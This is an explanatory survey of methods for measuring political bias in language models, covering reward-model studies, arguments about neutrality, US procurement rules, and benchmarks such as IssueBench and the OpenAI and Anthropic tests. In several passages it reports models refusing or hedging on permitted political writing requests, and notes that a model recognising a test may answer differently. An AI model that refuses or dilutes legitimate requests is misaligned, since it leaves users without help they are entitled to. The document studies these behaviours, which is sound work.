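If accurate statements favour one political side, a model can't be both fully accurate and exactly balanced. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between truthfulness and political bias in reward models, which score answers during training. They trained small reward models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to score true statements above false ones. The four training sets covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out false answers, and obvious everyday facts. They removed the few political examples they found.

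The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of statements that GPT-3.5 had written, each with a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic. The left-wing statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four training sets, and the gap usually grew with model size.

On one reading, left-wing positions agree with established facts more often, so a model that learns to recognise truth will lean left. Moving it to the centre would then make it less accurate. The removal of political examples supports this reading, and so does a check on writing style. Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that used only short word sequences, and it reproduced the lean for just one of the four training sets, so style probably doesn't explain most of the result.

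The other reading is that the lean comes from the texts and has little to do with truth. The models had already learned from a huge amount of text before they saw the true and false statements, and GPT-3.5 may have written more convincing statements for the left. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) later found 1.66 to 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the training sets it examined. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models (r = 0.88). With only eight issues, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.46 to 0.98, and it doesn't prove that the documents caused the models' stances.

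The results by topic fit this second reading better. Adding each topic's own effect to the overall effect gives these differences in reward for the models trained on truth:

| Topic | Right-wing minus left-wing reward |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

If established facts caused the lean, it should be strongest on subjects such as climate change, where scientific findings bear directly on the dispute. But it is much stronger on labour unions, where people disagree largely about values. A set of science questions can't show that unions are good or that the death penalty is right. A cleaner test would measure the lean separately for political statements that can be checked against evidence and those that can't.

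Another possible explanation for the left lean is that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that these aims overlap more with left-wing principles than with right-wing ones, so the lean would follow from values that developers chose deliberately. This could explain why Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean in three existing reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. A lean that comes from these values still isn't neutral, because people disagree politically about what counts as harm.

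### Whether full neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that a model cannot achieve it whatever it does. Recommending an option favours that option, and a moderate answer favours moderate views. Staying silent helps whoever is already stronger, as when other countries stay out of a conflict between a powerful state and a weak one. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance.

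They add that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and outsiders can't see the developers' intentions. There are also technical obstacles. Training data and human feedback carry biases, and because sampling is random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

This argument is persuasive against neutrality between all possible values. It is weaker against a narrower aim that a tester can define and check, such as giving supporters and opponents of a carbon tax equally good help. Fisher and colleagues accept that some limited forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share the underlying values, and they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality comes in degrees. The technical obstacles show only that neutrality is difficult.

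They propose eight ways to approximate it. Applied to the question about the carbon tax, these would work as follows:

| Approximation | What would happen | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may lose information they need |
| Avoidance | The model explains what a carbon tax is and stops there | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
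| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The slant can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same kind of answer | That answer may itself be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | The model adopts each user's own leaning | Users hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Users who know the leanings can still be influenced |
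| Neutrality through diversity | Companies offer models with different leanings | Users get contradictory answers |

Some of these definitions are incompatible. The rightward shift that Törnberg and Schimmel found when a conservative Republican was asking is a serious fault under uniform neutrality but close to the goal under reflective neutrality.

There are also objections to pursuing neutrality at all. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their views, and that companies have a right to free speech. If one side's sources are less reliable, equal coverage may also mean including worse information.

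### Stances that may not be a fault

Many people would not want a model to be neutral about racism. Fisher and colleagues cite the argument that staying neutral by doing nothing can make racism worse. Before testing four leading models of the time, they decided that questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights should ideally get a direct answer rather than a balanced one. GPT-4o answered these questions directly 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. A measure that rewarded balance on every subject would have ranked Claude above GPT-4o on these questions.

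Quizzes don't make exceptions of this kind. A model that rejects the PCT's statement about racial superiority moves away from zero.

The hard part is deciding how far an exception should reach. Equal rights for people of all races have very wide support. But people disagree about how much of an income gap discrimination explains, which is a factual question, and about whether universities should consider race in admissions, which is a policy question. A designer who exempts "anti-racism" as a whole would exempt all three. If the designer lists each exempt statement instead, others can see and challenge the choice.

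### What the US government requires

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), issued on 23 July, uses a different standard. It covers only models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among DEI concepts, and DEI is the only dogma it names.

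This kind of neutrality depends heavily on what developers intend and disclose. A company can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A political lean that a model picked up accidentally from web text would not break the rule on developers, although an agency might still object that the model was not a neutral tool.

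The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeated both principles but left out the reference to DEI. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its purchasing staff in May. Sellers must supply at least a usage policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, and the memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. The memo sets no pass mark, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

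The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, changed how strict its proposed clause would be. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, the March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles, while the June draft required contractors to ensure it. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the draft, and that the principles were among the disputed points.

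The final clause, effective from 19 October 2026, is less strict. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that it drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and most references to the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government may still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

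The Pentagon was stricter in the same week. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance mandatory and gives purchasing staff templates they can adapt to write both principles into contracts. In late 2026, a company may therefore face different neutrality terms for the same model, depending on which part of the government is buying it.

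### Choices the designer must state

A designer first has to state which country, language, date and opposing sides the measure covers. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where their neutral passages fell between passages for and against. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. A result for English prompts may therefore not hold in Spanish, even for the same model. The date matters because, as Fulay and colleagues note, a factual subject can become political and a political one can stop being controversial.

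The designer also has to say which questions count, which means separating questions of fact from questions of value and publishing any list of statements on which the model may take a side. The designer then needs to describe the ideal answer to each kind of request before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the designer could choose the definition that makes a favoured model look best.

For the carbon tax, such a statement might read:

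> The measure covers requests in English from US adults in 2026. The two sides are people who favour a federal carbon tax and those who oppose it. A user who asks for arguments should get equally good help for either side. A user who asks whether to adopt the tax should get the main considerations on both sides and no recommendation. Claims about the climate and the economy must match the evidence, and graders score them separately from balance.

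Of the four invented replies, only the one that accepts the warming and leaves the choice open could pass.

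## Choosing the issues and collecting realistic requests

After defining bias, a designer has to decide which issues to cover and how to ask about them. Either choice can produce a measured lean that has little to do with the model. A list with ten environmental issues and one on crime mostly measures how a model handles the environment, and a request for an essay on "the climate crisis" suggests which side to argue.

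### Taking issues from political science

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) based *Only a Little to the Left* on a theory of left and right. Political scientists generally define ideology as a set of connected, stable political ideas, so the team counted a model as biased only if it consistently favoured one side. A model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite has no measurable position. The team scored economic and cultural issues separately because research on the American public suggests that two dimensions describe people's views better than one.

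Faulborn and colleagues took their 89 statements from the Political Compass Test (PCT) and from a joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades to study people's attitudes. They distrust the PCT because its makers have published little about how they wrote and tested the items. Some items, such as the one on astrology, also have no clear link to politics, and others use loaded wording.

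Two authors labelled each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural. GPT-4 then wrote a paraphrase of each statement and a version expressing the opposite political view. Combining the original and these two versions with ten different openings gave 30 prompts per statement. Running each prompt three times on 11 models produced 88,110 answers, most of them free text. A trained classifier labelled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The team discarded the answers on which the classifier was less than 90% confident, a third of the total. This may have removed hedged answers more often than clear ones.

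For each side, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed with that side's statements from the share that agreed. The final score is

(support for right-wing statements − support for left-wing statements) / 2

and runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with left-wing statements 70% of the time and disagrees 20% of the time, so its support for the left is 0.5. If it agrees with right-wing statements 40% of the time and disagrees 50% of the time, its support for the right is −0.1. Its score is (−0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.3. A model that agrees with everything gets (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the habit of agreeing that distorts the PCT's social score cancels out.

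None of the models was clearly on the right. Chat models were further left than the base models, though GPT-4 was close to the centre. The PCT statements made GPT-3.5 look considerably more left-wing than the survey statements did, and they exaggerated the cultural lean of Llama 2 13B and two versions of Mistral 7B. Because the prompts, classifier and formula were the same for both sets, the gap must come from the statements. The two sets also ranked the models somewhat differently. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.71 on economic issues and 0.60 on cultural ones, where about one pair of models in five appeared in opposite orders in the two rankings.

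The example in the paper is less convincing. GPT-3.5 agreed with a PCT statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, and with a survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone. Faulborn and colleagues treat these as opposite answers, but plenty of people want generous benefits only for those willing to work. GPT-3.5 also gave the right-wing answer to the PCT item, so the example can't illustrate an exaggerated left lean.

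Survey items can mislead too. One praises a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections, and the opposite version, written by GPT-4, praises a democratic leader who is accountable to the people. Almost any chatbot would reject the first and accept the second. If the first was labelled right-wing, as seems likely, those responses count as two left-wing answers, although many conservatives would answer the same way.

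### From chat logs to 212 issues

Survey items have a documented history, but few people type them into a chatbot. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck et al., 2026) therefore took both its issues and its wording from what users had asked language models. It started with five public collections of conversations and kept only the user's first message from each conversation.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
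| First messages from users | 1.77 million |
| In English, without coding and other clearly irrelevant subjects | 408,100 |
| Political, according to GPT-4 | 32,100 |
| In a group of at least 15 similar messages | 19,600, in 396 groups |
| Issues | 212 |

To check GPT-4's selection, two people labelled 1,000 messages, and GPT-4 matched their labels 94.7% of the time. A program then turned each political message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings had similar lists, and grouped messages with similar lists. The team removed almost half of the groups, including 94 of near-identical spam and 39 of very toxic messages, and wrote one issue for each remaining group.

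The resulting set of issues is broader than most people's idea of politics. It includes 15 historical events, such as the Yugoslav Wars, and 14 issues about digital technology. Another 25 concern crime or hateful ideologies, on which most people would want a model to take a side.

Over 80% of the political messages came from two sources, WildChat and LMSYS, websites where people could try out various models. Their visitors may not resemble the users of a consumer app. Old logs also contain few messages about new subjects. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, searched the same messages and found four about the recent conflict between Iran and the US and Israel.

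### From messages to 2.49 million prompts

GPT-4 identified 8,700 of the political messages as requests for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into 3,916 different templates by replacing the subject with a blank and deleting any words that favoured a side. They kept everything else, including spelling mistakes. A request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]".

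Each issue has three framings: a neutral one, such as "the legalization of marijuana", and two that add a phrase such as "being a good idea" or "being a bad idea". Combining 212 issues, three framings and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts.

These prompts are closer to real use than a quiz, but they are not what users wrote. In 54% of cases, the students had to change more than the name of the issue. Users who want a one-sided text also rarely ask for an essay about "capitalism being good", and hardly anyone holds some of the positions in the prompts, such as climate change being good.

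Röttger and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 templates, or 636,000 prompts per model. They found that 250 templates with one answer each gave almost the same results for about a twentieth of the cost.

### Labelling the stance of each text

A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, read each text and chose one of six labels:

- 1: only arguments for the issue
- 2: mostly for, with a small mention of the other side
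- 3: neutral or balanced
- 4: mostly against, with a small mention of the other side
- 5: only arguments against
- refusal.

Two authors labelled 500 texts to test this classifier. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines precision (of the texts given a label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the texts that should have the label, the share that get it). Macro F1 averages this over all labels, counting rare labels as much as common ones. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Merging "only" and "mostly" raised it to 0.88, because most errors were mix-ups between the two. A later check on 900 texts from the main experiment gave 0.78.

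Röttger and colleagues also published the individual errors, which allow a more useful check. In the 900 texts, the classifier confused "for" with "against" only five times. It labelled 34 of the 157 neutral texts as taking a side, 22 as "for" and 12 as "against", so these errors partly cancel. In the first 500 texts, slightly more of them went to "against". A truly neutral model should therefore look nearly neutral when averaged over many issues, but on a single issue the errors could all go in one direction.

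### What the models wrote

The team tested eight models in November 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and added Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3 in July 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results are mainly useful for judging the method.

With neutral framing, each model gave one label to at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. That label can be "neutral", so this consistency isn't always a sign of bias. The table counts the issues on which GPT-4o-mini gave one label to at least half of its texts.

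| Framing | Only for | Mostly for | Neutral | Mostly against | Only against | Refusal | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 55 | 69 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 32 |
| Positive | 90 | 77 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 33 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 111 | 0 | 15 |

GPT-4o-mini took a side by default on 111 issues, or 52%. At least 86 of these were not about crime or hatred, since only 25 issues in the set were. The model was most consistently positive about subjects such as gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, and most consistently neutral about subjects such as the ethics of abortion.

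Part of that contrast may come from the wording. "The ethics of abortion" names a debate, while "the reduction of carbon emissions" and "helping the homeless" name goals. Asking for a text about a goal is close to asking for a text in favour of it. The wording "whether governments should limit carbon emissions" might have produced more balanced texts.

When asked for one side, the models usually complied but often mentioned the other side as well. GPT-4o-mini did this consistently on 77 issues with positive framing and 86 with negative framing. Röttger and colleagues regard this hedging as a mild distortion, since the user didn't ask for opposing views. That view is reasonable for a debate speech, but a reader of a newspaper article might welcome a mention of the other side. Hedging matters more for bias when it is more common on one side than the other, as it was here. The more positive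 a model's default texts were on an issue, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request (r = −0.58).

Röttger and colleagues call the models strikingly similar. They compared the models' label distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The least similar pair, DeepSeek-v3 and a Qwen model, averaged just under 0.03. That is a larger difference than it looks, because the divergence is also about 0.03 when one model supports a policy in 60% of its texts and opposes it in 40%, and another does the reverse. Within a family, such as the Llama models, typical values were around 0.003, equivalent to a gap of about six percentage points in support. The models disagreed most clearly about China, where Qwen and DeepSeek mostly wrote positively about the political system and the others did not.

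### The net stance score

A designer can identify a political lean from a stance on an issue only by comparing that stance with something political. Röttger and colleagues used iSideWith, a website where millions of volunteers answer yes-or-no questions about policy. Twenty of its questions matched issues in their set. For each of those issues, they calculated a net stance score, which is the share of texts in favor minus the share against.

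Suppose a model is asked for 1,000 texts about an issue. It refuses 20 times and writes 120 texts that are entirely for the issue, 430 mostly for it, 300 neutral, 100 mostly against it and 30 entirely against it. Its net stance is (120 + 430)/1,000 − (100 + 30)/1,000 = 0.55 − 0.13 = +0.42. If 80% of Democratic voters say yes and 20% say no, their score is +0.60. If 30% of Republicans say yes and 70% say no, their score is −0.40. The model's score is 0.18 away from the Democrats' and 0.82 away from the Republicans'.

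All the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. Grok-3-mini's distances were similar, at 0.27 and 0.72.

The score makes a neutral model seem to lean towards the party whose voters are more divided. In the invented example, a model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0, which is closer to the Republicans (0.40) than to the Democrats (0.60). Anyone who reuses the score should therefore also report the distances for a perfectly neutral model. On same-sex marriage, this comparison would strengthen the finding that the models are closer to Democrats. In the results, Democrats score +0.96 (though +0.88 in an example elsewhere in the paper), Republicans −0.24 and the models between +0.91 and +0.95. A neutral model would have looked Republican, because 0 is closer to the Republican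 score.

The models were also more extreme than the voters of either party on eight issues, but this comparison is less meaningful because a model can score as extreme by consistently leaning one way. If every text it writes is mostly in favour, with a sentence for the other side, it scores +1, the same as a party whose voters all say yes.

### Whether the template creates the lean

Chalkidis tested whether the templates affect the result. His prompts covered six topics and asked for a piece of writing, for information or for the model's opinion. He built 2,700 prompts from templates and had Claude Opus 4.8 write another 2,700, using real messages as examples. Three people then ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them, with 1 being the most likely. The average rank was 1.25 for real messages, 1.26 for Claude's prompts and 1.53 for the templates. Three language models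 distinguished the templates from the rest even more sharply. A model that recognises a test may answer differently, though Chalkidis didn't check this.

He gave both sets to GPT 5.4 mini and had three other models grade its answers. The table shows how far the average answer to neutral prompts was from the middle, on a scale where 2 means completely one-sided. The first number is for templates and the second for Claude's prompts.

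| Topic | Information | Opinion | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.63 / 0.39 | 1.03 / 0.30 | 1.56 / 0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 0.79 / 0.06 | 1.16 / 0.26 | 1.36 / 0.02 |
| Immigration | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.46 / 0.00 |

The larger leans were towards urgent climate action, Ukraine and more open immigration. Chalkidis attributes them to the phrases that filled the blanks. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" implies that a response is needed, and "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" implies that Russia is to blame. He wrote these phrases himself, so the experiment shows that a badly chosen phrase can produce a lean, but it doesn't measure how wrong the IssueBench results are.

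It also doesn't prove that Claude's prompts give the right answer. Claude wrote the neutral ones to sound like an even-handed user, who may ask for balance more often than ordinary people do. Only real messages could settle this, and there were too few. For example, the logs contained only nine requests for writing about immigration.

### Other places to find requests

Researchers can also collect requests from social media. PARETO, a benchmark in which people on opposing sides judge the answers, takes its prompts from Reddit posts. These posts cover recent subjects in people's own words, but their writers were addressing other people, not a chatbot.

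A third option is for researchers to write the prompts themselves, as OpenAI did for its own evaluation. They then have complete control, so they can include a matching request from each side on every issue. But the test will also reflect their idea of what a conservative or a progressive would ask.

Role-play over several turns can put pressure on a model in ways that a single request can't. *PoliticsBench* has 20 scenarios on subjects such as unions, healthcare and surveillance cameras. Each has four stages, in which the model reacts to a conflict, weighs competing loyalties, states what is non-negotiable before a deadline, and finally explains what it sacrificed. Three language models score each reply on ten traits, five of which count as left-wing and five as right-wing. They also rate the model's commitment to a position from 0 to 5. Commitment averaged 3.08 for a direct political question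 and 4.47 during the role-play.

More committed replies do not necessarily give a more accurate picture of the model. Asking for "non-negotiables" is another kind of forced choice, and the paper concedes that a reply may reflect the character rather than the model. Scores also became more sensitive to paraphrasing in the later stages.

The choice of traits creates a further problem, because "nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing and "moral certainty" as right-wing. A reply with full marks for nuance, none for certainty and middling scores on the other eight traits gets +18.75 on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). This probably explains why the graders gave a deliberately balanced test answer +15.5. The models that looked left-wing should be compared with +15.5 instead of zero, and some then barely lean at all. Gemini, for instance, scores 28.4 overall in one of the paper's tables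 and 14.2 in another.

| Source of requests | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real chat messages | Users really sent them | Few or none on many issues |
| Templates from chat messages | Same requests for every issue | The phrase in the blank can suggest a side |
| Prompts written by a model | Natural wording and full coverage | May share the writing model's habits |
| Reddit posts | Recent subjects in people's own words | Not addressed to a chatbot |
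| Prompts written by researchers | Exact matching of opposing sides | Depend on the researchers' assumptions |
| Role-play | Shows choices under pressure | Mixes the model with its character |

### How the list of issues can tilt the result

IssueBench gives every issue equal weight, although the number of messages behind each one ranged from 15 to 540. This is simple, but it can change the overall result. In this invented example, negative scores mean left and positive scores mean right.

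| Issue | Model's lean | Share of users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-inclusive language | −0.8 | 5% |
| Carbon emissions | −0.6 | 15% |
| Immigration | +0.1 | 30% |
| Taxes | +0.2 | 50% |

The average is −0.28, a noticeable left lean, when the issues are weighted equally, but exactly 0 when they are weighted by requests. If the designer splits carbon emissions into three issues, such as emissions, renewable energy and sustainability, and the model leans −0.6 on each, the equal-weight average becomes −0.38. IssueBench contains closely related issues, including "environmental sustainability" and "the reduction of carbon emissions".

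No set of weights is neutral. Weighting by requests describes what the average user sees, but it reflects the interests of the people whose requests were logged. Weighting by what voters consider important suits a study of elections, but gives little weight to subjects that matter greatly to a minority. The 20 matched issues in IssueBench have a similar limitation, because they are the ones that happened to appear on both lists, and the website's volunteers are not a random sample of voters.

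Restricting the prompts to writing requests also leaves out most political use, since only 27% of the political messages in the logs asked for writing. A request to argue for one side tests a model's obedience as much as its opinions. In Chalkidis's experiment, GPT 5.4 mini's answers were more one-sided when writing on request than when giving information or an opinion. The prompts are also all in English, though other researchers have adapted the approach to Chinese, and *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) applies it to the Swedish election of 2026.

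For a new measure, a designer could start with 40 issues from a published source, such as polls on what voters consider important, and merge those that overlap. Supporters and opponents of each policy should check that the phrase describing it is neutral, and using two different phrases per issue would show how much the wording matters. With 250 requests for each phrase, each model would receive 20,000 requests, divided among writing, information and opinion in roughly the proportions found in real logs. Opposing one-sided requests would add to that total. The designer should publish the result for every issue, along with the average under at least two sets of weights and the average with each policy area left out in turn. If the lean disappears when environmental issues are left out, for example, it is limited to that area.

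## Scoring written answers with model graders

A test with 20,000 requests per model produces far more text than people can read, so designers usually have a second language model, the grader, score the answers. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring a text's content and style separately, and measured both in 11 open models writing about issues such as reproductive rights and climate change.

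The sentences "a carbon tax would add $30 to a household's monthly bills" and "a carbon tax would squeeze another $30 a month out of struggling families" make almost the same claim, but the second sounds hostile. A text can also be one-sided in calm language if it lists three costs and no benefits. Bang and colleagues judged style by how positive or negative the words were. This is easy to check, but word counts don't show whose view a word expresses. "Opponents call the tax a disaster" contains a very negative word, although the writer is only reporting an opinion. A model grader can usually distinguish reported opinions from the writer's own, but its own tendencies affect the scores.

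### How a grader works

The designer writes a rubric, or set of scoring instructions, and puts it in a prompt with the user's request and the model's answer. The grader replies with a score, often after listing its reasons. People then score a sample of the same answers with the same rubric, and the designer compares their scores with the grader's. IssueBench's stance classifier was a simple grader of this kind.

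Suppose a rubric gives 0 to an answer that treats both sides fairly and 1 to an answer that favours one side. The invented reply that recommended a carbon tax also mentioned the tax's cost to poorer households. The grader might score it 1 because of the recommendation, while two people score it 0 because it mentioned a drawback. The rubric is too vague about recommendations, so the designer should add a rule for them before using the grader on thousands of answers.

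### OpenAI's test

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test that grades one answer at a time. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, and the topics come from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions with different slants: liberal charged, liberal neutral, neutral, conservative neutral and conservative charged. The neutral question about the border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The conservative charged one begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

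The grader looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes. The examples here are invented answers to the question "Why are politicians robbing drivers with a carbon tax?"

| Axis | Example |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | "This so-called 'robbery' exists only in partisan talking points." |
| User escalation | "Drivers are right to be furious about this theft." |
| Personal political expression | "I think the tax is a mistake." |
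| Asymmetric coverage | The answer lists three costs and no benefits. |
| Political refusal | "I can't discuss tax policy." |

GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, was both the grader and one of the four models under test. It listed the problems on each axis, scored each axis and then gave a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI wrote reference answers as examples of good answers and used them to check the grader while refining the rubric. Even these did not score zero, so a model's score is best compared with theirs rather than with zero.

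The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the two GPT-5 versions scored about 30% lower than its earlier models. Neutral and slightly slanted questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced moderate bias, mostly personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

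That last result is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative questions differ in more than their political slant. The charged liberal question about the border asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative one asks why the military isn't making the border safer. One may be more provocative than the other. The test also penalizes unrequested opinions equally whether they are left-wing or right-wing, so it measures how much bias an answer contains but not whether the model leans left or right.

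### Why the figure for all ChatGPT traffic is so small

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about code, recipes and holiday plans, where political bias can hardly arise. OpenAI says the figure is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions.

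A rate of 0.01% is 100 responses per million. What that means for someone who asks about politics depends on how many of the million are political:

| Political share of all responses | Political responses per million | Highest possible rate of bias among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |

In the public chat logs behind IssueBench, about 1.8% of first messages were political, which is close to the middle row. At that share, political bias would still be rare. But if the grader recognised only half of the biased answers, the true rate would be twice as high. The estimate also needs a cut-off above zero, because even the reference answers score above zero, and OpenAI doesn't state where it put the cut-off. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that the public probably perceives more bias than OpenAI's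 results suggest.

A company that publishes a figure like this should add the rate among political requests, and preferably the rate for each slant.

### Anthropic's paired requests

A month later, Anthropic published a test that compares a model's answers to two requests from opposing political sides. It has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, covering nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Anthropic had used a manual version since February 2025.

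Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria: whether both requests got equally good help (even-handedness), whether an answer acknowledged the other side (opposing perspectives), and whether the model refused.

*Clash of Languages*, by Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, applied Anthropic's rubric in 16 languages and printed the full instructions. For even-handedness, the grader picks A if the model was more willing to help the first side, B if it was more willing to help the second, and C if it treated both the same. The grader should consider the strength of the evidence and the persuasiveness of the writing when the requests are for arguments, and completeness, clarity and accuracy when they are for information.

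Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay supporting a federal carbon tax and another asks for one opposing it. The model writes both:

| | Essay for the tax | Essay against the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Names a country where emissions fell after a similar tax, with figures | "Studies show that prices would rise" |
| Persuasiveness | Opens with a farmer whose fields flooded | Dry summary in general terms |
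| Opposing view | None | Two sentences on why many economists like the tax |
| Refusal | No | No |

Neither answer in the pair is a refusal, and one acknowledges the other side. The grader should choose A for even-handedness because the essay for the tax is better supported and more persuasive. A grader that checks only whether the model wrote both essays would choose C.

The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that the grader judges even-handed:

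| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. (Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected it 11 days later.) Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. Anthropic treats acknowledging the other side as a good sign, but, like the hedging in IssueBench, it indicates bias only if the model does it more often for one side.

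The percentage of even-handed pairs also doesn't show which side the uneven pairs favour. A score of 94% leaves 81 uneven pairs. If 40 favour one side and 41 the other, the cause may be chance, but if 75 favour the same side, the model leans that way. Amayuelas and colleagues reported the two directions separately for 11 models and found that 13.4% of pairs favoured the "pro" side and only 1.2% the "con" side. The models also hedged more when arguing the con side, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and did so in all 16 languages.

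The "pro" side is not always left-wing, because the topics include security measures and defence operations as well as environmental policies. But the models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, where the pro side is usually the left-wing one in American politics. Amayuelas and colleagues did not check these grades against human grades.

### What agreement between graders shows

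Anthropic tested its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade a sample of the same answers. On even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with it on 94% of pairs and GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar exercise, people agreed with each other on 85%.

These percentages overstate how well the graders agree, because most pairs are even-handed and graders would often agree by chance. Suppose two graders each call 90% of pairs even-handed, roughly the average in the table of scores. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa is the fraction of the remaining 18 points that the graders achieve. For agreement of 92%, it is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, and for 85% it is about 0.17. The real values depend on the mix of pairs in each sample, but even 85% agreement can be only slightly better than chance.

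*Clash of Languages* compares three graders, two of which were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of 2,419 pairs even-handed, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% of the same pairs that way. Their kappa was 0.28, although these three figures imply that they gave the same verdict on about 88% of pairs.

In Anthropic's test, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade answers to 250 prompts, then examined the disagreement by hand. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one merely said that the issue was complex and people disagreed. It also rated pairs even-handed when both sides got help but one got much better arguments. Claude rated such pairs uneven. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore depends partly on a strict reading of the rubric.

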